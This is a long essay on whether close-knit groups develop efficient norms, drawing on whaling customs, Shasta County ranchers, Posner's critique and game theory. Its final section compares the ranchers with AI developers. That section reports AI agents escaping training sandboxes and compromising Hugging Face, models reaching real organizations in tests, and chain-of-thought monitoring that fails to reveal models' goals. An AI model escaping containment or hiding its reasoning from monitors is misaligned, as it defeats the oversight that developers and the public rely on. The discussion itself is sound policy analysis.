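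Deal's history of the American rule is more damaging. According to *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, Americans had adopted the rule that iron holds the whale by the mid-eighteenth century, while hunting right whales and bowheads in the North Atlantic, so they did not invent it to deal with sperm whales. Ellickson could still attribute the rule to drogues, which early New England whalers had copied from Native Americans. But when American crews moved from the sperm whale grounds to the bowheads of the North Pacific in the 1840s, they kept the old rule. Ellickson himself suggested that the fast-fish rule might have suited these slower whales better, and that Americans may have had trouble switching back. Keeping the old rule therefore looks more like habit than a calculation of costs.

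### What Deal's evidence leaves standing

If Deal is right, Ellickson's claim about the content of whaling norms loses much of its support. Ellickson can't show that whalers chose the most efficient rule for each fishery if they had no settled rule there or had brought one from somewhere else.

The claim that a close-knit group can keep the peace without courts has much better support. Deal found no evidence of violence at sea over a contested whale, although whalers often fought aboard ship and in port. He attributes this restraint partly to discipline, since mates were unlikely to start a fight without their captain's orders. Captains had good reason to stay on friendly terms. Angela Fernandez, reviewing Deal's book for Jotwell, notes that a captain might need another's help in ice or a storm, and that it was often better to split a whale quickly and go after the next one.

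Whalers who settled disputes in this way resemble the ranchers of Shasta County more than Ellickson's account of them suggests. The ranchers also relied on a general idea of fair dealing rather than an exact formula. Ellickson had assumed that clear rules save people the effort of arguing, but Fernandez points out that the whalers' vague standards were remarkably good at preventing both violence and lawsuits. Perhaps bargaining took little effort among captains who knew each other. The hypothesis would then fit both clear rules and hardly any rules, and would predict little about either.

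It is also unclear whether the compromises maximized anything. Deal concedes in his 2011 paper that whalers settled disputes in ways that maximized the group's welfare, but he writes in his book that nobody can say with authority whether their practices maximized profits or were even particularly efficient. The book's position is easier to defend, because no one has compared what whalers earned under different rules.

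Ellickson and Deal also disagree about why the customs sometimes failed to prevent lawsuits. All the American cases came from the Sea of Okhotsk, and most of the disputes began in the 1850s and 1860s. Ellickson suspected that whalers in a declining industry expected few future dealings and so had less reason to cooperate. Legal History Blog's *Deal on Collapsing Customs in the Whaling Industry* (2012) gives Deal's alternative, that unusually erratic catches in those waters strained the customs too much. In the same period, many of the same men hunted in the western Arctic, where catches were steadier, without going to court. This counts against Ellickson's explanation, because the industry was declining there too. But one of the lawsuits came from 1852, which Jotwell reports may have been the Okhotsk fishery's best season ever. Five cases are too few to decide between the two explanations.

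### Whaling in a laboratory

An experiment can avoid the problem of explaining customs after the fact, because researchers can write down their predictions before anyone has made a rule. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) reports such an experiment with 144 university students in 24 groups of six.

Each student moved a figure around a computer screen and threw lines at drifting circles, which stood for whales. The instructions never mentioned whaling. A student who caught a circle alone earned $1. If two caught the same circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents disappeared. If three caught it, each got 11 cents. The students had good reason to leave a circle alone once someone else's line was on it, but nobody made them do so. Between rounds they could chat and send each other money.

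Students could buy a plain line for 10 cents or a colored line for 20 cents, which marked the circle even if it got away. Students who followed the fast-fish rule had no use for the mark, while those who believed that iron holds the whale could use it to prove a claim.

Six of the first 12 groups hunted "right whales", and the other six hunted "sperm whales". A first line caught a right whale 75 percent of the time, but a sperm whale, which moved 50 percent faster, only 25 percent of the time. The students played 13 rounds in pairs and then 13 in groups of six. Wilson and colleagues predicted that the fast-fish rule would be more common with the easy prey, and the iron-holds-the-whale rule more common with the hard prey.

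Neither prediction came true. Only three of the 12 groups largely stopped throwing lines at circles that someone else had already caught hold of. All three hunted the easy prey, and in their chats they agreed on something like the fast-fish rule. One student warned, "if you steal another person's hit we all lose 50". The other three groups with easy prey averaged 8 wasteful throws a round, compared with 1.8 in the first three. All six groups with hard prey made more throws that fit the fast-fish rule than its rival, so the two kinds of prey did not produce different rules of capture.

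Wilson and colleagues then sorted students by how they behaved. They had 12 at a time hunt the easy prey in pairs. Without telling the students, they put the three pairs with the fewest strikes on each other's circles into a "civil" group and the other three into a "rude" one. Over the last six rounds with easy prey, the civil groups averaged 9.3 wasteful throws in total and the rude groups 29.3. In five of the six civil groups, more than 80 percent of the remaining throws fit the fast-fish rule.

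They concluded that the other essential factor was civil-mindedness, meaning that from the start members do not put their own interests above everyone else's. The sorting partly guaranteed this result, because the civil groups consisted of people who had already been leaving a circle alone while someone else's line was on it, and that is most of what the fast-fish rule requires. The experiment shows that restraint carried over from pairs to larger groups, but not where the restraint came from.

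The final stage came closest to testing Ellickson's main idea. The software switched every group to the hard prey for 13 more rounds without announcing it. In the civil groups, wasteful throws began to rise again, as one would expect if the old rule no longer suited the prey. But use of the rule that iron holds the whale stayed flat in the civil groups and fell in the rude ones. Wilson and colleagues thought the civil groups might have been developing a new rule. Half an hour may have been too short to find one, but the possibility that they would have found one later is not evidence for the hypothesis.

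The experiment does not refute Ellickson either. His hypothesis is about people with continuing relationships. These students were together for less than two hours and had no reputation to protect afterward. The design also left out overhunting, because new circles appeared every round no matter how many the students had caught.

### A fair test

A fair test would start with groups that a researcher had independently judged to be close-knit. For each group, the researcher would list the rules it could have adopted and estimate how many lost catches and arguments each would cause. The researcher would have to write down which rule the hypothesis predicts before anyone looked up the actual one. For whaling, this would mean estimating how often lines broke, how long crews chased wounded whales and how many carcasses they lost.

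Evidence of the rules should come from ordinary hunts as well as from lawsuits. Ships' logbooks and captains' letters might record whales that crews shared without a quarrel. The sample should include groups whose customs failed and be large enough that one unusual fishery could not determine the result. The test should also count losses in later seasons, so that a rule would not qualify as efficient merely because it helped whalers kill more whales this year.

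Nantucket captains took their customs with them around the world, so two fisheries may have had the same rule simply because the same men hunted in both. The most useful cases would therefore be those in which the same people changed prey or equipment. If, within a few seasons of changing prey, whalers usually switched to the rule the researcher had predicted, the hypothesis would have passed a hard test. If captains usually kept their old rule, tradition would be the better explanation.

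## Can close-knit groups keep norms that make them or others worse off?

Everyone who writes about norms accepts that some groups have bad ones, as McAdams and Rasmusen point out. The dispute is about close-knit groups, and several legal scholars doubted that even these reliably find the better rule or give up one that has stopped working.

### Eric Posner's inefficient norms

The legal scholar Eric Posner (1996) argued in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* that the norms of close-knit groups are likely to be inefficient under many plausible conditions, meaning that members fail to gain all they could by acting together. He attributed this to hidden information, strategic behavior and moral tradition.

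Hidden information and strategic behavior can keep two neighbors from building a fence that is worth more to them than it costs. In a hypothetical case, a fence would cost $4,000. A breeder with 30 registered cows would gain $3,600 from it, and the rancher next door, who has 90 ordinary cattle, would gain $900. They should build it, because together they would gain $4,500. But the local rule divides the cost by the number of animals, so the rancher would owe $3,000 for a benefit of $900, and he refuses. The breeder won't pay the full $4,000 for a benefit of $3,600.

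Both would gain if they agreed on a different split, such as $3,300 and $700. But neither can see what the fence is worth to the other. The rancher can say he has no use for it, the breeder can say his cows are nothing special, and each may hold out for a better offer until they give up on a deal. They would then lose $500 between them.

Moral tradition matters because, in Posner's view, norms begin with people's more or less spontaneous approval or disapproval of behavior, which they describe as a rule only later, if at all. Judges also rely partly on their sense of justice, but they try harder to stay consistent with earlier decisions. A sense of justice that suited old conditions may outlast them. Bob Moquet's belief in a divine right to turn his herd loose in summer made more sense when few people lived below the mountains. But most residents disagreed with him, so in Shasta County this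 tradition survived among a few men rather than in the general norm.

An outdated norm is also hard to replace. Many people must change how they react, whereas a new statute needs the agreement of only a small number of politicians, who meet often and have committees to study problems. Suppose a stricter norm on roaming cattle would be worth $10 a year to each of 200 ranchette owners and cost ten ranchers $100 each. The ranchette owners could pay the ranchers their $1,000 and still be $1,000 ahead, but nobody has the authority to collect the money. But Posner acknowledged that norms respond better than statutes to the needs of the people they govern, because everyone who lives under a norm helps to make it by approving or disapproving.

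He also considered three tests of whether a rule is efficient. Rational people might have chosen it under conditions that lead them to maximize wealth, it might have survived competition with other rules, or it might match what an economic model recommends. Ellickson's explanations of the whaling customs rely mostly on the third test, which is the easiest to pass after the fact.

Part of the disagreement is over what "efficient" means. Posner compared norms with everything the members could gain together, whereas Ellickson also counted the cost of achieving those gains. If the breeder and the rancher would have to spend $600 worth of time finding out what the fence was worth to each of them, they do better to lose the $500 and keep dividing its cost by the number of cows each owns. This answer works for the fence, but if a defender can attribute every failure to the cost of avoiding it, every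 norm will count as efficient. The defender has to estimate that cost independently, and Ellickson seldom had the figures to do so.

### Whether courts should follow norms

Posner concluded that legislatures and courts often produce more efficient rules than groups do, and that the state can help correct bad norms. Ellickson was more willing to trust groups. According to Rock and Wachter's *The Enforceability of Norms and the Employment Relationship* (1996), he thought a utilitarian judge should defer to the customs of merchants or ranchers who deal with each other repeatedly, so long as they can't use those customs to impose losses. According to McAdams's *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (1997), the economist and legal scholar Robert Cooter similarly wanted courts to enforce an industry's norms where the industry's structure makes them likely to be efficient.

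Rock and Wachter thought courts should generally leave norms alone unless the parties have written them into a contract. Their main example was the nonunion American workplace, where about 90 percent of private-sector employees worked. Employers there followed a clear norm against firing people without good cause, but the law usually let them fire anyone for any reason. Where the parties were free to choose a different legal rule, they generally kept this one. Rock and Wachter inferred that the norm served both sides, but that neither wanted a court to decide what counted as good cause.

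The same reasoning applies to trespass in Shasta County, where a judge who enforced the local norm would have to decide how much lost grass a good neighbor puts up with and which favors the two neighbors had exchanged over the past ten years. Neighbors can settle this with little effort because they keep only a rough account. A norm can therefore be efficient but unsuitable for a court to enforce.

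Rock and Wachter also doubted how far Ellickson's findings extend. They called cattle ranching a "somewhat marginal case" because losses were small, infrequent, and tended to fall on both sides. They argued that the option of a binding contract probably protects people who rely on norms from being exploited, and faulted Ellickson for not considering this. If they are right, a norm may work well partly because people could turn to law when the stakes rise.

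As Posner himself described, economists who study politics expect legislators to favor concentrated interest groups, which weakens his case for preferring the state. Ranchers may gain more from a rule than they spend lobbying for it, while each of the other residents loses too little to fight it. The way Shasta's supervisors handled petitions after the Round Mountain closure suggests that they were open to such pressure. McAdams and Rasmusen describe the choice as between "the purposeless inefficiency of norms" and "the purposeful inefficiency of law".

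### Where efficient norms would come from

The Shasta trespass norms show that sensible rules can arise without being debated by an assembly, though not that they usually do. This is good evidence against a view that Cooter (1993) described in *Against Legal Centrism*, his review of Ellickson's book, which he called the most systematic and thoughtful study of customary law in recent years. Cooter wrote that many scholars think rational rules require deliberation and debate, and therefore regard customary law in a modern economy as a leftover, like the human appendix.

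David Friedman thought the book failed to explain why norms tend to be efficient. "Well-designed rules suggest a designer," he wrote in Reason, and the trespass norms had none. He proposed that competition among small groups tends to make norms efficient, based partly on how quickly whalers seemed to have adjusted their rules when they hunted new species. Deal has since weakened that evidence by finding that American whalers kept their old rule when they moved from sperm whales to bowheads.

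Even fast competition between norms may not favor the better one. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2001), in *Competing Norms and Social Evolution*, used evolutionary game theory, which studies how behavior spreads when people adopt whatever does well. They showed that efficient norms sometimes prevail, but that evolution leads away from efficiency in many games representing basic dealings in property, accidents and contracts. They also described how law can correct this.

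A game called the stag hunt shows how a worse norm can prevail over a better one. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Ranchers might face a similar choice when deciding whether to breed better cattle. A rancher who buys a good bull and pens up his poor ones does well if his neighbor does the same, but wastes his money if the neighbor's poor bulls roam. The first number in each pair is the first rancher's payoff.

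| | Second improves his herd | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First improves his herd** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First does not** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a rancher has no reason to cheat a neighbor who cooperates, because cheating would earn him 3 instead of 4. Neither rancher wants to stop improving his herd if both are doing it, but if neither is, neither wants to start alone.

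Suppose many ranchers deal with neighbors at random and copy whatever has worked best. If a share *p* of them improve their herds, improving yields 4*p* on average and not improving yields 3, so improving is better only if *p* is more than three quarters. If half the ranchers start out improving their herds, they average 2 while the others get 3, so they gradually give up. If 80 percent start out improving, they average 3.2 and the rest join them. The norm that would give everyone 4 therefore dies out unless more than three quarters of the ranchers follow it at the start.

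Even if ranchers occasionally switched norms by mistake or as an experiment, the group would have the worse norm most of the time over the very long run. More than 75 percent of them would have to switch by chance to move the group to the better norm, but a little over 25 percent would be enough to move it back.

*Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996), a working paper, presents an evolutionary model with a better outcome. It also assumes that people usually choose their best reply but sometimes make mistakes. In this model, people must agree on the rules to deal with each other at all. Over the long run they settle on rules that are efficient, and fair in the sense that no one's expected payoff is at an extreme.

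The difference is what happens to someone who follows a rule alone. In an example from McAdams and Rasmusen, two drivers get 7 each if both keep right, 6 each if both keep left and nothing if they choose differently. Keeping right is better once more than 6/13 of drivers, about 46 percent, do it. The better rule needs fewer followers than the worse one, so mistakes tend to move drivers toward it. In the ranchers' game, the worse choice is safe whatever the neighbors do, and the better one becomes worthwhile only when 75 percent of them make it.

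Most of Shasta County's trespass norms are easier to start than herd improvement. A rancher who phones about a stray loses only a few minutes if his neighbor never returns the favor. Two neighbors who share a fence can also talk, and in the stag hunt each can believe the other's promise because neither would gain by breaking it. Mahoney and Sanchirico's result is a bigger problem for norms that many people must adopt at once. If 10 percent of ranchers improve their herds, they come out ahead only if they can reserve about 72 percent of their dealings for one another and leave the rest to chance. Merchants may be able to choose their partners that selectively, but ranchers can't choose their neighbors.

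Groups can also get stuck with a norm that everyone would like to change. In *Social Norms, the Invisible Hand, and the Law*, Anomaly and Brennan imagine a tribe whose members need a common way to dispose of animal carcasses. Two members get payoffs of 20 and 25 if both burn the carcasses, and 35 and 30 if both bury them. But either one would get only 10 by burying while the other burned, so they keep burning unless someone persuades them to switch together.

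In Ellickson's 1991 book, norms had no identifiable author. In his 2001 essay "The Market for Social Norms", he gave a role to "norm entrepreneurs", a term he adapted from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Anomaly and Brennan quote him as describing these people as having "superior technical intelligence, social intelligence, and leadership skills". According to McAdams and Rasmusen, he also compared their ability to change norms with the government's.

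This fills part of the gap that Friedman found. A respected rancher who persuaded more than three quarters of the others to buy good bulls in the same year could move them all to the better norm. But a persuasive leader may promote a rule that mainly benefits himself or his friends, so the hypothesis still needs a reason to expect good leaders to succeed more often than bad ones.

Other models explain why norms last without showing that they are good. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak show how people who are only roughly rational can develop norms of punishing those who wrong someone else. They find that in a large class of games, behavior is stable only with such norms, but the stable behavior need not be the best available. In *Cognitive Biases and the Evolutionary Origins of Zero-Sum Norms*, Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2025) explain why people keep acting as if one person could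 gain only at another's expense, even when this undermines cooperation and investment. They attribute this to limited rationality and differing biases.

### Norms that rest on esteem

McAdams explained the origin of norms differently. He argued that people's desire for others to think well of them can create a norm under three conditions. Most people in the group must approve or disapprove of the same behavior, there must be a risk that others will find out who does it, and nearly everyone must know both of these things. Punishing an offender takes no effort, because people only have to think less of him. *Self-esteem and social esteem* adds that people form such opinions more or less spontaneously.

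The desire for esteem may be weak at first, but McAdams showed how it can grow into a powerful norm. Suppose 40 households live along a road, and some keep rusting cars in their yards. Each of these households loses $1 worth of esteem for every neighbor whose yard is clear. When ten yards are clear, the pressure is $10, so households that can remove their cars for less do so. If this brings the number of clear yards to 25, the pressure on the rest rises to $25 and more of them clear their yards, and so on, up to $39 for the last holdout.

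That pressure can make the group worse off. Suppose removing the cars would cost the last holdout $35, and each of his 39 neighbors would value the better view at 50 cents, or $19.50 in all. If they had to pay him to remove the cars, they would offer at most $19.50, and he would keep them. But if their disapproval bothers him as much as losing $39 would, he spends the $35, and the group as a whole loses $15.50.

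McAdams and Rasmusen call rules of this kind "nosy" norms because they regulate behavior that barely affects anyone else. A majority may use them to impose its tastes on a minority that loses far more than the majority gains. Disapproving of someone is easy, which helps explain who takes the trouble to punish cattle trespass, but it also removes a check on bad norms. Judge Richard Posner and Rasmusen argued that because norms can be bad, the difficulty of creating them may sometimes benefit society. Norms are also hard to get rid of, so a group may accumulate many of them even if it rarely creates a new one.

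People also compete for esteem. McAdams wrote about relative esteem, which one person can gain only if another loses it. If ten ranchers each spend $1,000 on a finer gate to outdo the others, they may all end up with the same standing as before and be $10,000 poorer as a group.

A norm can survive after most members have stopped believing in it, because people respond to what they think others approve of, which they may misjudge. McAdams and Rasmusen cite the economist Timur Kuran's work on people who hide their real opinions. His examples include communist regimes that seemed to have public support until most citizens suddenly discovered that the support was not genuine. An outdated local custom could survive in the same way if nobody wants to be the first to criticize it.

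In *Group Norms, Gossip, and Blackmail*, McAdams also described how gossip helps people work out what a norm requires, and how open criticism can reform a norm that works badly. Members of a close-knit group hear about each other's behavior, which should help them learn what their norms require. It may also make bad norms harder to reform, because everyone would hear who had criticized them.

Shasta County's norm against lawsuits could have become wasteful in this way. Residents admired people who bore their losses, so someone might have given up a large, justified claim to keep their neighbors' respect. But Ellickson found that people with unusually large losses were more likely to ask for money. As his hypothesis predicts, the norm was weakest where following it would have cost people the most. Nosy norms would be more likely in matters he didn't study, such as how neighbors lived and kept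 their yards.

### Motorists, ranchette owners and who counts as a member

McAdams and Rasmusen describe Ellickson and Cooter as optimistic about norms within a group but pessimistic about norms between groups, because members of one group have no incentive to consider the other group's losses. Ellickson's hypothesis concerns only the welfare of a group's members, so it predicts some norms that make society as a whole worse off.

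Suppose ranchers could hire herders for $2,000 a year to keep their cattle off a highway, preventing collisions that kill $1,500 worth of cattle and cost drivers $6,000 in damage and injuries. Ranchers and drivers together would be $5,500 better off, but the ranchers would lose $500, so they would not develop a norm of hiring herders. The Moquets' habit of suing truckers who had killed their cattle fits this pattern. Drivers had to rely on the law, and Rock and Wachter treat collisions with motorists as cases that law inevitably governs.

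But many of the motorists who waited for Frank Ellis's herds on the Oak Run Road lived nearby and could gossip about him or complain to the ranchers who knew him. If Ellickson is right, most ranchers should have been more careful on local roads than on a highway full of truckers, even if traffic and speed were the same. Nobody seems to have checked this, though it would be a good test of whether norms protect only members.

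Norms can do outsiders much more harm than a dead cow and a damaged truck. In *Cooperation and Conflict* (1995), McAdams studied racial discrimination as a way for a group to raise its status. McAdams and Rasmusen cite his work on why such norms are both stable and inefficient, and note that market competition may not end discrimination if social norms require it. Brundage and Tavani (2022) model discrimination as an activity that wastes society's resources but persists because it preserves the dominant group's relative position. Members of such a group may be close-knit, generous to each other and quick to punish anyone who treats outsiders as equals.

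Ranchette owners are harder to classify as outsiders than truckers are. Suppose a norm of tolerating mountain cattle saves ranchers $500 a year and costs ranchette owners $800. The norm maximizes the group's welfare if the group includes only ranchers, but not if it includes all landowners. Someone who decides who belongs to the group after seeing the norm can make the hypothesis fit either this norm or its opposite.

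The boundary should instead depend on power and information, which Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group requires. By that standard, most ranchette owners seem to have been members in their dealings with most ranchers. They lived nearby, heard the gossip and could threaten a rancher's cattle. They were not members in their dealings with Ellis, because they had no power over him. Membership may therefore vary from one relationship to another, which makes it hard to speak of the group as a whole.

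The norms do not look like a scheme by ranchers to exploit newcomers. Cattle owners were responsible for their animals, and ranchette owners without livestock paid nothing for boundary fences. The main exception was lumping, the practice of putting up with minor damage, which gave ranchette owners without animals nothing in return. Yngvesson's account of the local hierarchy suggests that these owners may have had little choice but to go along with it.

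Rock and Wachter complained that Ellickson never made clear whether the norms had to benefit every member or only raise the group's total welfare. His final wording requires only higher total welfare, so a ranchette owner's losses do not contradict it.

### Whether motives matter

Most ranchers in Shasta County explained their duty to control their cattle in moral terms. Critics can object that people follow norms because they believe the norms are right or fair, not because they have worked out what maximizes everyone's welfare.

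Ellickson doesn't need to deny this for most purposes, because his hypothesis is about what norms require, not why people obey them. A rancher may fix his fence because he would be ashamed not to, and fixing it may still be the cheapest way to prevent trespasses. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, observes that several mechanisms often sustain the same norm.

A conscience can even benefit the person who has it. Posner and Rasmusen describe a young woman looking for a job that is worth 40 to her. Her work is worth 50 to the employer, and her wage costs him 40. She could also steal 30 from him without getting caught. If she felt no guilt, she would steal and he would lose 20, so he doesn't hire her. If stealing would make her feel more than 30 worth of guilt, she stays honest, he gains 10 and she gets the job. Her conscience helps her get the job only if the employer can tell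 that she has one. Neighbors who have known each other for years can usually tell, so a rancher who sincerely feels responsible for his cattle may find it easier to get help.

Moral beliefs may also come after a practice instead of causing it, as they did with driving on the right. We therefore can't tell from the ranchers' moral language whether a sense of right and wrong produced the trespass norm or resulted from it.

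But motives do affect which norms survive. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose argument McAdams and Rasmusen summarize, point out that parents teach many norms to young children and back them with guilt. These norms tend to be simpler than the best rule would be, and they are hard to change when conditions change. For example, it is easier to teach a child never to break a promise than to teach when breaking one is justified. If ranchers believed that charging by the head was the only fair way to pay for a fence, the breeder and his neighbor might refuse any other split and leave the $4,000 fence unbuilt. If they cared mainly about their joint welfare, they would look for another way to divide the cost. How neighbors behave in such cases would show whether fairness or welfare determines the rule.

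One could rescue the hypothesis by counting the pleasure people take in a fair result as part of their welfare. McAdams and Rasmusen agree that such feelings count toward welfare, but warn that the argument "can be called in to defend any policy that some people favor". They want evidence that the feelings are strong enough to matter.

### Which objections succeed

None of these arguments refutes the hypothesis outright, because Ellickson claimed only a tendency and limited it to everyday dealings within close-knit groups. Mahoney and Sanchirico do refute one common argument for it, that competition between norms will eliminate inefficient ones. Without that argument, the hypothesis depends on people noticing a better rule and persuading enough others to adopt it, which is much easier for two neighbors than for a whole county.

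Posner's argument narrows the hypothesis. He said the usual version applies to well-informed and "similarly endowed" people whose cooperation does not harm others. These conditions are narrower than Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group, and they fit two ranchers with similar herds better than a rancher and a retired couple with a garden. The esteem theory narrows the hypothesis further, to behavior that affects the neighbors enough to justify the pressure they apply. It also implies that the hypothesis would be false for a large part of everyday life if close-knit groups regularly used disapproval to enforce burdensome rules about harmless behavior when they could easily have dropped those rules.

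Ellickson never claimed that norms protect nonmembers, so harm to outsiders does not undermine his hypothesis as a description. But it is a strong reason not to treat a group's norms as good just because they maximize its members' welfare. The objection from moral conviction matters only where the rule people think is fair differs from the one that would leave them best off, which is rare when a stray cow has eaten a few dollars' worth of grass.

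## Would norms of this kind restrain AI developers?

Ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County had conflicting interests and mostly ignored trespass law, yet they usually kept stray cattle from becoming a serious problem. Perhaps the few companies that develop the most capable AI systems could restrain one another in the same way. People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control often argue that only governments can restrain its development, because companies racing to build it won't stop on their own, but Shasta County looks like a counterexample.

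Nobody appears to have applied Ellickson's work to AI developers, so this comparison starts from the conditions of his hypothesis. He expected good norms in groups whose members keep dealing with each other, can easily learn how others have behaved and have some power to punish them. He limited the claim to everyday matters and assumed that basic protections of persons and property were already in place.

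At least some developers think they are moving too fast. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Kolt (2024) described the industry's underinvestment in safety as a market failure.

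### Restraint in late 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped part of its own work. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

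In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox built to contain it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up time and money for safety. But OpenAI made the decisions itself and did not describe any rival that would have punished it for continuing. Ellickson would class such restraint as personal ethics, rules that people enforce on themselves, rather than norms.

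The broadest promise came on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the companies had agreed to internal risk reviews, outside auditors and independent review of the auditors' reports by each company's board (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

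Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

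A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin noted, they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

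Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI systems must not be left to improve themselves without human oversight, but argued that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game and push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which the measure does not cover.

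A norm needs a shared rule, some way for others to notice when someone breaks it, and a penalty that they impose.

| Form of restraint | Shared rule | How others could see a breach | Penalty from other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | None, since OpenAI set its own terms | Only through what OpenAI discloses | None |
| White House Accord | General duties to review and audit | Outside auditors, whose reports go to each company's board | None reported |
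| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Proposed limits, the first one unspecified | Perplexity scores, with nobody assigned to check them | None specified |
| Kaplan's reply | A shared aim, but doubts about the measure | Anthropic's published figures | None so far |

By December 2026, the companies had begun to discuss a rule and to publish some of the information they would need to enforce it, but they had not arranged to punish anyone for breaking it.

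### How developers differ from ranchers

Ranchers in Shasta County dealt with the same neighbors over water, fences, brush fires and strays, so a man who lost hay to a neighbor's cattle had many chances to get even. The leading AI developers also deal with each other repeatedly. Several of them work together on ways to test models through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one such test, which measures how much a model improves novices' success rate at simulating the core steps of a biological attack. But the companies mostly deal with each other as competitors for customers and researchers. They seldom need a rival's help the way a rancher needs a neighbor's, so a company that breaks a safety norm would lose little help by it.

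Information about AI developers is also harder to get. A rancher could read the brand on a stray cow and hear from others how quickly its owner usually came for his animals. Much of what matters about an AI developer's conduct involves models that nobody outside the company has seen. Outsiders can test models already on the market, but those tests don't cover models still in training. OpenAI's September pause, for example, followed an escape from a training sandbox.

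The proposed limits would depend on perplexity per token, which is hard to compare between companies. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read, and each company divides text into them differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity per token is 2² = 4. If the second divides it into 80, its perplexity per token is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The second model would seem less capable, and so further below the limit, although it predicts the passage just as well. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character of an agreed text, but they would still have to keep that text out of their training data.

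Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that time came from the later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have done little to slow it.

A rancher whose cattle got out could count the ones that were left, but a company may not even know how its own models behave. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Research by Anthropic and others has shown that this text does not always accurately reflect the model's goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

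Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. If other developers did the same, these evaluators could act like the judges at medieval fairs, who investigated disputes and left the punishment to other merchants.

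The merchants could punish a cheat by refusing to trade with him. It is less clear what one AI developer could do to another. It can criticize a rival, withhold safety research from it, hire away its researchers or lobby for laws that would hurt it. Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use, could do a developer much more damage by refusing to sell to it, but would lose a customer.

Developers can most easily punish a rival that races ahead by racing too. This resembles tit-for-tat, but it causes the harm the norm was meant to prevent. People in Shasta County evened up by taking back roughly what they had lost, and then stopped. A company that speeds up to punish a rival can't easily limit the effect to that rival, and once it has trained a more capable model, it has little reason to give the model up. Sabotaging a rival's computers would be closer to shooting a neighbor's steer,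 but it would be a crime and might cause a dangerous accident.

Shasta residents could also forgive trespasses because most losses were small. Some AI incidents may be small enough too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained access to real organizations during tests. Companies that have all caused such incidents have reason to tolerate one another's, much as ranchers tolerated stray cattle because they expected their own to stray some day. But Anthropic has warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported. Nobody could absorb a loss of that kind and wait for a favor in return. It would also prevent the usual sequence in Shasta County, from a phone call to gossip to a threat, which gave an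 offender several chances to improve.

Ranchers expected to be neighbors for decades, while AI developers may think that one of them will soon win. This difference matters in the repeated game. Suppose two developers face the ranchers' payoffs: 3 each per round if both go slowly, 1 each if both race, and 5 for one that races alone. If racing brings permanent retaliation and *d*, the weight on the next round, is 0.9, going slowly is better, as it was for the ranchers.

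Now suppose that a developer racing alone for one round has a chance *q* of gaining a lead so large that its rival can never catch up or retaliate. It earns 5 in every later round if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Its average payoff in later rounds is 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, compared with 3 for going slowly, so it loses 2 − 4*q* per later round on average.

| Chance of a decisive lead | Average loss per later round | Value today of all later losses (*d* = 0.9) | Gain now | Better choice |
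|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | Go slowly |
| 25% | 1 | 9 | 2 | Go slowly |
| 44.4% | 0.22 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| 75% | −1 (a gain) | −9 (a gain) | 2 | Race |

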